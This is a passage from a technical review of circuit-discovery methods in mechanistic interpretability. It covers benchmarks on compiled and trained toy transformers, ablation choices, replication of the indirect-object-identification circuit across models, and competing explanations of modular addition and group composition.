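Each of the residual stream's 14 dimensions has a known meaning. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. Researchers can therefore read the mechanism directly from the network. Conmy and colleagues used this model and another compiled model to test ACDC.

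However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has a part of the residual stream to itself. RASP also can't express a component that only makes some tokens more likely than others, as the name movers in the IOI circuit do.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them with a narrower residual stream. The x-proportion model did as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). It apparently encoded each number's target position differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

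### Training a network to follow a circuit

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers that were trained by gradient descent but should still contain a known circuit. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of IOI. The main evaluation covers the IOI model and 16 of the program models.

The training builds on an earlier method called interchange intervention training, which uses activation patching as a training signal. Researchers first assign each step of the program to a part of the network. Training then repeats the following procedure:

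1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and one step of the program.
2. Run the program on the base input, but give the chosen step the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, and replace the output of the assigned part with its output on the source input.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the program's.

Suppose the base is "xacx", the source is "aaxx" and the chosen step is the marking of x's. The source's marks, 0, 0, 1, 1, replace the base's, so the program now outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The network can match this only if the assigned part carries the marks and the later parts use them as the program does.

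This procedure never intervenes on parts that have no assigned step, so those parts can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three nodes, only one of which should compute 3x + 2. If the other two output x and −x, they cancel out, and the network gives the right answer both normally and when the assigned node is patched. But the answer changes if only one of the spare nodes receives its value from another input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the answer should be 5, but patching the node that outputs x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

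Strict interchange intervention training adds a loss that penalizes this:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, output on b with spare part V taken from s)

The sum runs over pairs of base inputs b and source inputs s, and y_b is the correct answer for the base. A spare part can still contribute a constant, but the answer must not depend on which input the part's value came from. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly without any intervention.

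Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both kinds of patching test on every validation example. In a separate check, patching a part outside the circuit changed the answer on at most 9% of inputs in any model, and usually on none. Without the strictness loss, some of these parts had much larger effects. For the 69 models added later, they patched several parts outside the circuit at once during training, because parts patched only one at a time can learn to act as backups for one another.

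### How realistic are these networks?

One check compared the weights of the compiled and strictly trained models with those of ordinarily trained networks on the same tasks. For the x-proportion task, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and the ordinary network's was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. Another check ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated the nodes it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies and those of ordinary networks was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

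Both checks support the claim that the new models are more realistic than Tracr's. But the models trained without the strictness loss, in which parts outside the circuit affect the answer, scored slightly better (0.12 and 0.86). Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to interpret. The ordinary networks in the comparison are tiny and each perform a single task, so a close match to them is not evidence that the new models resemble a language model.

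### Which method came first?

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 models and calculated the AUC for the edges of each known circuit. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Edge-based Subnetwork Probing was close behind, followed by the node-based version and then EAP. A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than one from node-based Subnetwork Probing about 74% of the time and higher than one from EAP about 91% of the time. It is higher than one from edge-based Subnetwork Probing only 54% of the time, so that difference, though statistically significant, means little in practice.

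This result is clearer than those from the comparisons on human-made circuits, but it contradicts one of them. Syed and colleagues found that EAP did better than ACDC on two of three language tasks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every patching test. EAP relies on those gradients, so its last place may reflect how these networks were trained more than how well it works on ordinary ones.

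When the circuit is known, researchers can also count wrongly added edges and missing edges separately, which they can't do with an uncertain human-made reference. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reused the 16 models to compare a new method, CircuitLasso, with EAP and EAP-IG. Missing edges made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had the same error counts on 11 of the 16 models, and EAP-IG missed an average of only 1.65 edges per model, so networks this simple leave little room to distinguish between good methods.

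### The right answer depends on the ablation

Even in a compiled model, the circuit isn't fully settled. Miller and colleagues examined the direct edge from the input to the second attention layer in the x-proportion model. The head uses this edge only to get each character's position, which it needs for line 2 of the program.

Resampling replaces the edge's value with its value from another string. The characters are different, but the position information is the same. Since the head uses only that information, the edge is not part of the circuit under resampling. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the head cannot select the earlier positions and the edge has to be in the circuit.

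Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. But all three algorithms they compared (ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP) used resampling or an approximation of it. An algorithm could therefore score lower for leaving out an edge that had no effect under the ablation it used. Miller and colleagues adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges and used the reference circuit that matched resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in one that reverses a string.

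The program lists the steps of the computation, whereas a circuit lists the connections that must remain intact when the ablation replaces everything else. Selecting the earlier positions is a step in the program, but its result is the same for every string of a given length. Whether the circuit should include it depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and the program doesn't specify this.

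InterpBench has the same problem because its training defined "outside the circuit" by patching between inputs. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed parts instead of patching them, parts outside the known circuits often mattered. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median part outside the circuit changed the answer on 75% of inputs, although patching it had no measurable effect.

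Ablating all the parts outside the circuit together also hurt performance, even when averages replaced their activations. In the InterpBench version of the x-proportion model, the output was almost never within 0.05 of the correct proportion, and was within 0.25 only 84% of the time. The models that output categories did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. A circuit deliberately built into a network can therefore still fail a strict faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-ablation results may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but point out that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

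Converting a list of nodes into a list of edges also requires deciding which edges to include. Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models in their edge-based tests, where copying only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the original node-based test had preserved. They therefore kept every outgoing connection of each circuit node and checked that the converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original.

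### Do the results carry over to language models?

Lindner and colleagues say researchers should treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method. Compiled models are simpler than trained ones and fit existing ideas about how transformers work, so a method might succeed on them by exploiting that simplicity.

Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are very small and contain only one circuit each, so the results may not represent larger models. They still call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find these circuits won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. This argument is good when a method fails because it can't handle even a simple, clean circuit, but weaker when the failure comes from a peculiarity of the test models, such as the small gradients that may cause EAP to fail. Lindner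 and colleagues also suggest that some methods may depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

In InterpBench's IOI model, patching a single part of the circuit changed the answer on a median of 99% of prompts. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same test to the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the median was only 1.4%. Some parts outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it, even excluding the first MLP block, where patching changed almost every answer. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's computation may be more spread out or redundant. A method that finds the few parts with obvious effects would do well on the InterpBench model but might struggle with GPT-2 small.

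Trained language models also use the same parts for many tasks, whereas an InterpBench model performs only one. Mueller and colleagues call the InterpBench tasks relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still listed transfer to naturally trained transformers as an open concern.

Geng and colleagues ran the closest available test of transfer, using four discovery methods on both types of model. The table gives the average Q of the resulting circuits, in per cent. Q is their measure of a circuit's agreement with the full model's answers, except for Greater-Than, where it is the share of valid years.

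| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten InterpBench models, average | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| IOI | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

EAP-IG did best on all ten InterpBench models but on only one of the four language tasks. Edge-SP averaged 98% on the InterpBench models but only 33% on Acronym. The choice of models also matters within InterpBench. EAP scored at least 95% on eight of the ten models, and its low average comes almost entirely from the other two, where it scored 26% and 59%. Faithfulness misranked 8.7% of circuit pairs on InterpBench, about half the rate on the language tasks.

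These figures don't fully answer the question of transfer, because they measure behaviour rather than agreement with the known circuit, and many of the differences on the language tasks are small. The Acronym results for EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC come from at most six distinct circuits per method. A direct test would need a naturally trained language model whose circuit is known for certain, and researchers use artificial models largely because they lack one.

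Related evidence comes from "model organisms", language models that researchers train to show an unwanted behaviour so they can test whether interpretability methods detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 of them, made with seven training techniques. How easily the methods could interpret a model depended strongly on how it had been trained, even after controlling for the strength of the behaviour. More realistic training often made the models harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also found that measures of a model's quality, such as how well it had kept its general abilities, predicted how well interpretability methods recovered the planted behaviour.

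Both studies give a reason to doubt rankings that rely on a single way of making test models, though neither tests circuit discovery. Training networks to implement the InterpBench programs by several methods, then repeating the comparison, would help show whether EAP came last because of its algorithm or because of how the networks were trained.

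## Do independent studies of the same task agree?

Nobody knows the true circuit of a naturally trained model, so the main check on a published circuit is whether other researchers find it too. "Replication" can refer to at least four such checks, which support very different conclusions.

| What researchers do | What agreement would show |
|---|---|
| Rerun the published code on the same model | The reported numbers follow from the stated procedure |
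| Search the same model with another method | The parts found do not depend on one method |
| Look for the same roles in another model | The circuit is not peculiar to one network |
| Work out the algorithm again without using the earlier answer | The explanation is more than one team's way of describing the network |

For IOI in GPT-2 small, reruns have mostly exposed hidden choices, such as the four-prompt average that Miller and colleagues traced to the public code. Different methods agree only partly on which heads are involved. In the CircuitKIT comparison, the best algorithm found ten of the 15 known heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* also tests the connections between heads. It checks the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, what feeds the S-inhibition heads' values, and what feeds the induction heads' keys, and it compares IOI prompts with matched prompts that repeat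 no name. But it starts from the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned, so it tests their account and is not a fresh analysis.

### The same roles across Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the IOI circuit in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. For each checkpoint they kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance. Every model except the smallest learned IOI, and the models that learned it ended up about equally good at it.

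Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model kept performing the task because other heads took over. A list of heads therefore describes one checkpoint, and finding different heads in a later checkpoint doesn't refute it.

The roles lasted longer than the heads. Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter model and then measured three of its steps with path patching:

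importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating everything that could act there

The name movers and copy suppression heads together scored above 70%, and the other steps generally above 50%. These scores stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Pythia differed from GPT-2 small in two ways. Its copy suppression heads correspond to GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. In Pythia, these heads help the model predict the right name, because both names are already likely by that point and the heads lower the logit of the one that occurs more often. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model also has no duplicate-token heads, although larger Pythia models do.

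This is good evidence that the roles recur, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is the same. The team followed the original IOI analysis and kept a head only if it passed a test for an expected role and ablating it lowered the logit difference, so they would have excluded a head that helped in an unexpected way. A score of 50% also means that other components account for half of the effect at that step. The study covers a single model family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently.

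### Mamba and a two-head transformer

Mamba is a language-model architecture without attention heads. It reads text token by token and carries information forward in a hidden state, and each layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring positions. The 26 GPT-2 heads can't have exact counterparts in Mamba, so studies of the two models can agree only about the algorithm.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer version of Mamba with 370 million parameters, which gets about 96% of their prompts right. They focused on three-name prompts, in which two friends give something to the third, because they found results from two-name prompts misleading.

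To find where information moves between words, the researchers fed corrupted input to the convolution in every layer, which stops task-relevant information from passing between positions. They then restored one layer at a time, choosing the most helpful one each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always restored first. Its convolution shifts each name's information one position forward, and the layer writes its result only at the last word. The researchers could make the model output a different name by editing the representations in this layer.

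They describe this as a partial account. It shows that patching methods work on Mamba and locates a bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether Mamba eliminates the repeated names, as GPT-2 small does, or singles out the remaining name in some other way. *Towards Universality* (2024) found a similar bottleneck for induction in a Mamba model with about half as many layers. Patching the hidden state mattered most at layer 17, somewhat at layer 20, and very little at other layers.

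*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) did find a different algorithm, in tiny transformers trained only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input is a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. At the end marker, the model should give the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are only 60 possible inputs. A one-layer model with one attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, but with two heads it was always right.

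The output of one head points roughly towards the sum of the two names, and the output of the other towards the right name minus the wrong one. If R and W are the directions for the right and wrong names, then

(R + W) + (R − W) = 2R

and the wrong name cancels out. The real heads fit this only approximately, since the second one also has some of the sum in it.

It is less clear how the second head tells the names apart. Adhikari reports that it attends to whichever opening name is not repeated. But in a one-layer model, the end marker has the same query in every input, and a name's key depends only on that name and its position. The ratio of attention between the two opening names therefore can't depend on which one is repeated. The reported pattern presumably arises from averaging over names, so it can't be how the head finds the answer in each input.

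Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because those models learn many tasks at once. That may be true, but the symbolic task is also much easier than the original. It has one fixed layout, and every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so there were no unseen prompts to test the model on. The result shows that IOI in this reduced form doesn't require GPT-2's chain of heads, but it gives little evidence about whether a model trained on ordinary English could perform IOI without such a chain.

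### Can GPT-2 small do the task at all?

Studies disagree even about whether GPT-2 small solves IOI. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that it does not. If this is right, researchers have run hundreds of experiments to explain an ability the model lacks.

| Source | Right name beats the wrong name | Right name beats every other token |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.3% | – |
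| Mueller and colleagues | – | 92% |
| Xu | 57% | 13% |

Xu's 13% and the original 99.3% are not directly comparable because Xu's figure requires the right name to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, whereas the original requires it only to have a higher logit than the other name. But a gap remains under the original scoring, where Xu's result is 57% and guessing would give 50%. Mueller and colleagues' 92% is based on the model's most likely next token, so it measures essentially the same thing as Xu's 13%.

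The prompts don't seem to be the cause either. Xu used 500 sentences of the usual form ("When Mary and John went to the store"), with 42 names and both orders of names. Three larger models preferred the right name on at least 99.6% of the same prompts. Xu chose names that are single tokens for those three models but doesn't mention GPT-2's tokenizer, which may split some of them. That could lower GPT-2's accuracy somewhat, but probably not from 99% to nearly chance.

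The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The paper calls its model "GPT-2 124M" but doesn't identify the weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the companion paper that introduces the method, uses the same label for a network that has GPT-2's architecture but not OpenAI's weights, and that was trained on FineWeb-10B, a collection of web text.

A result near chance would be unsurprising for that network, because it may not have learned the task yet. In Pythia, name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. The name of the FineWeb dataset suggests that this network was trained on about 10 billion tokens, but the true amount may be much lower. Xu puts a later phase of 8,000 training steps at about 0.5 billion tokens. If the batches were the same size throughout, the 17,600 steps on FineWeb would come to about 1.1 billion.

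This explanation is an inference from the two papers, and Xu does not discuss the conflict with the original figure. Running OpenAI's weights on the same 500 prompts would settle the question. The evidence strongly favours the original claim, since Mueller and colleagues measured 92% for GPT-2 small even though the correct name had to score higher than every other token. Model size is not the obstacle either, since Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia learns IOI with 160 million parameters, although Xu presents one billion as the scale at which models in Xu's study begin to solve it reliably.

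### Do three larger models use three circuits?

The rest of Xu's study, which doesn't depend on GPT-2, compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. Name movers, for example, are heads that attend from the last word to the right name more than to the repeated one. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages. The table gives the change in how often the right name is the top prediction, in percentage points.

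| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model, and Xu concludes that it makes no sense to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability. The numbers support a narrower conclusion, partly because the score combines the ability to predict that a name comes next with the ability to choose the right one. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top prediction is right on only 58.6%, because words other than names often score higher. Its choice between names was already almost perfect, so the 26 points it gains when its previous-token heads are removed must come from names outranking other words more often. The same applies to the 7 points Pythia gains when its name movers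 are removed. In Mueller and colleagues' results, the top-prediction measure also gives the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 an oddly low score of 69% on IOI, well below GPT-2 small.

The models look more alike when compared by logit difference, which isolates the choice between names. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changes its top predictions but lowers its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so heads of this type matter in all three models.

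Redundancy could also explain why the name movers seem useless in Pythia. In GPT-2 small, other heads compensate for lost name movers, so Xu's test would make the name movers look unimportant there too. Pythia behaves as if it has similar backup heads. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone leaves about 57% of top predictions correct, but removing the name movers as well lowers this to 37.6% and turns the logit difference negative. Xu's result is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers play a large role in Pythia models, because path patching measures what a head contributes directly, before other heads can compensate for its loss.

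Pythia collapses without its previous-token heads and the other two models don't, which is a real difference between them. GPT-2's circuit suggests a possible reason: its induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but its duplicate-token heads do not. A model that detected the repeated name with duplicate-token heads alone could work without previous-token or induction heads. However, Xu didn't test duplicate-token heads on IOI, and this explanation doesn't account for why removing Pythia's induction heads has so little effect.

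Some of the other contrasts shrink under a better control. Xu compared each group with random heads from the same layers. In OLMo, the first random set slightly improved the score, which made the effect of the S-inhibition heads seem infinitely larger than chance. Across ten random sets, the average loss was 6.6 points, about a fifth of the loss from the S-inhibition heads. The loss from OLMo's name movers was 17 points, compared with an average of 9.6 for random heads (standard deviation 8.8), so that result is barely distinguishable from chance.

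Each of the three models also comes from a single training run, and results can differ between runs. For a companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points on a task that requires retrieving a codeword from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, the method selected four heads in the last two layers. Some of the difference between Pythia and OLMo could therefore be variation between training runs.

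Even in that experiment, the circuits overlapped more than their lists of heads suggest. Removing the first run's four heads from the second model lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, slightly more than removing the four heads selected for that model did. Xu concludes that both models use the same first-layer heads. But the reported controls for the second model come only from its last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

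### Two ways to add on a circle

With IOI, researchers can rarely write down the whole computation, so it is hard to say when two models use the same algorithm. Modular addition makes this easier. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p, much as 9 o'clock plus five hours gives 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113 and found an algorithm based on rotation:

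1. Turn each number into an angle. With w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa).
2. Add the angles by multiplying these values:
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

With p = 7 and k = 1, one step on the circle is about 51.4°, so to add 3 and 6, 3 becomes 154.3° and 6 becomes 308.6°. The first identity gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2.

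With 113 numbers and k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. Each value arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores well for one k usually scores badly for another.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm in similar networks. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In a transformer with uniform attention, the attention layer can only average the two numbers' representations and can't multiply them. Adding the pairs gives

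cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sines follow the same pattern. The result points along half the total angle, or directly opposite. The later layers in effect double the angle, which removes that ambiguity, and the score for c becomes roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both methods give the right answer, but only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs. With p = 7, both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 give 2:

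| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either sum | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pizza, 1 + 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pizza, 3 + 6 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to distinguish the algorithms. Small changes in the architecture or the random starting point could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks appeared to run several procedures in parallel. These results are consistent with what Nanda and colleagues found in their own network, but they show that networks trained on the same sums, with the same circular representation of numbers, need not combine those numbers in the same way.

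Later work questions how much these networks differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) studies whole groups of neurons instead of single ones, and reports that networks with uniform and with learned attention build equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also give a single description of the known solutions, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and only the correct answer fits every group. Two networks can both match that description and still differ in how their scores depend on a − b, so part of the dispute is about how much two computations may differ before they count as different algorithms.

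### Matrices or cosets?

The dispute over group composition is harder to resolve by choosing a level of description. A group is a set of operations that you can carry out in sequence and undo. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this with representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to every operation so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would multiply the matrices for its two inputs and score each answer c by

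trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the networks' weights, activations and outputs such representations could explain. They found the same family of solutions throughout, but different runs learned different representations, so universality held for the general method and not for its details.

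In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined individual neurons in networks trained on S₅ and the larger group S₆, and reached a different conclusion. The neurons responded to cosets, which are sets of related operations. One coset in S₅ contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in position 1 to position 3. If the first rearrangement does this, and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, together they move the object from position 1 to position 5. Enough partial facts of this kind determine the answer, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices.

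The two accounts make some of the same predictions. Any function that depends only on where one object goes can be written using a constant and a single four-dimensional representation of S₅. A network built on these cosets will therefore have that representation throughout its outputs, so finding it there, as Chughtai and colleagues did, can't show which account is correct. Both can be right about which patterns occur, but they conflict over what the hidden layer computes. On that question, the neuron-level evidence favours cosets, at least in the networks that Stander and colleagues studied.

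In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the earlier accounts and tested the result more strictly. They used their explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it with less computation than checking every input would take. An explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee or none. For S₅, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The combined account is therefore the best supported of the three, although it did not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of the networks.

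These teams could test one another's claims because they all studied the same group, S₅, and anyone can train a small network on it. Stander and colleagues' objection would have been weak if the earlier paper had studied a different task, since each account could then have been true of its own task. The IOI prompts also made results on language models comparable, so a score of 57% looked wrong beside one of 99.3%. But comparing scores on the same prompts could not show that two papers were probably using one name for two different networks, so a shared task also needs an exact record of the weights.

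## Does the explanation hold when the prompts change?

An explanation of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" should also hold for prompts that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues attributed three steps to their circuit: list the names, drop any that repeat, and output the one that remains. This can be tested on prompts where both names occur twice, since the second step would remove both and leave no name to output.

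### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tried this on the full model, GPT-2 small, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Any extra sentence might hurt a small model's performance, so they also ran a control in which the middle sentence repeated John instead of Mary. The logit difference was then 3.64, slightly better than usual, and the wrong name scored higher in only 0.4% of cases.

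The control makes it fairly clear that the model relies on detecting repeated names. But GPT-2 small still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than three quarters of the difficult prompts, and the three steps don't explain why. Wang and colleagues noticed that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behavior their analysis didn't cover. They also conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

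In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the circuit and the model on prompts of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, by adding "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench." The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each type. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's.

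| Prompts | IOI circuit | GPT-2 small | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention, while the circuit's barely changes. On TripleIO, the circuit prefers the right name more than two and a half times as strongly as the model does. Nainani and colleagues designed the prompts to make the circuit fail. They expected it to answer "John" on TripleIO because Mary is now the most repeated name, although the original three steps don't distinguish two mentions from three.

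They also state that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. This figure looks like the average logit difference converted into a probability (a difference of 2.118 gives 0.89) rather than a share of prompts, so it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' 23.4%. The two average logit differences are comparable, though, and they differ a good deal (2.118 against 1.23), even though both sets of prompts add one mention of the indirect object. Evidently, the wording of the added sentence or of the templates matters too.

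### How the ablation supplies the answer

The circuit's success on these prompts comes from the way researchers test it. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and the test ablates them everywhere else. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect:

1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect two repeats, one at the second "Mary" and one at the second "John".
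2. The ablation replaces their output at the second "Mary" with averages from prompts in which no name occurs twice. Only the repeat of "John" remains visible.
3. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on information about "John" alone.
4. The name movers avoid "John", attend to "Mary" and raise the right logit.

In effect, the experimenters give the circuit the name to avoid by labelling the prompt. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", S2 being the second mention of the subject. They traced it through the heads by comparing how much attention each gives to the two repeats. Duplicate-token head 3.0 attends to them about equally in the full model but strongly favours John's in the isolated circuit. The same shift then appears in induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and finally in S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends to the second "John" about twice as much in the circuit as in the model.

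Ordinary IOI prompts could not have revealed this problem, because they repeat only one name, "John", so there is no competing repeat for the ablation to hide. The high logit differences on DoubleIO and TripleIO therefore don't show that the circuit can handle such prompts.

The same objection applies to some of the evidence that the circuit is general. Nainani and colleagues report that most of its heads kept nearly the same attention patterns on the new prompts, typically within 0.05. But they measured those patterns in the isolated circuit, where the ablation hides the change in the prompt. In the full model, the patterns of several heads, including the name movers, changed more.

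### Ten more edges

To find out what GPT-2 small does with these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored paths that the ablation had removed. The ten paths from the second "Mary", two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads, brought the circuit closest to the model. With these edges, the S-inhibition heads receive evidence that both names are repeats, and the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO drops from 2.722 to 1.621. The circuit then does worse at the task but matches the model better, with a faithfulness of 0.765. Adding ten more edges, from the third "Mary", gives a logit difference of 0.974 on TripleIO and a reported faithfulness of 0.778 (dividing the published logit differences gives 0.79).

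The new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. Nainani and colleagues report this as an overlap of 100% in nodes and of 92% or 85% in edges. The edge figures are less impressive than they sound because the search started from the original circuit and added to it, so adding ten or 20 edges could only produce overlaps of 110 of 120 or 110 of 130. Such a search also can't show that the model still needs each of the 110 edges on the new prompts.

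Path patching gives better evidence of reuse. On the new prompts, the original name movers still had the largest direct effects on the logits, and no other head had a large enough effect to be counted among them. The same four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. GPT-2 small therefore probably uses the same main heads for all three kinds of prompt, though the extended circuits leave more of the model's preference unexplained than the original circuit does on ordinary IOI.

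Even though the model reuses the heads, the three-step procedure would need an extra rule for choosing between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually answers correctly. Nainani and colleagues also suggest that previous-token head 2.2 helps make the choice, because it favours whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is Mary. These two observations are hard to reconcile, because a clearer record of Mary's first mention should make her name easier to recognise as a repeat, and so make the right answer less likely. Nainani and colleagues left the details of this mechanism to later work.

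### Swapping circuits between prompt variants

A test of one circuit on two kinds of prompt is narrow. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant works on another. Seven are variants of IOI, including some with three people instead of two, passive sentences, or letters in place of names. Another 17 are variants of entity binding, in which the model reads where several objects are (e.g. "The medicine is in box D") and then has to name the contents of one box. The remaining eight cover addition and completing repeated sequences.

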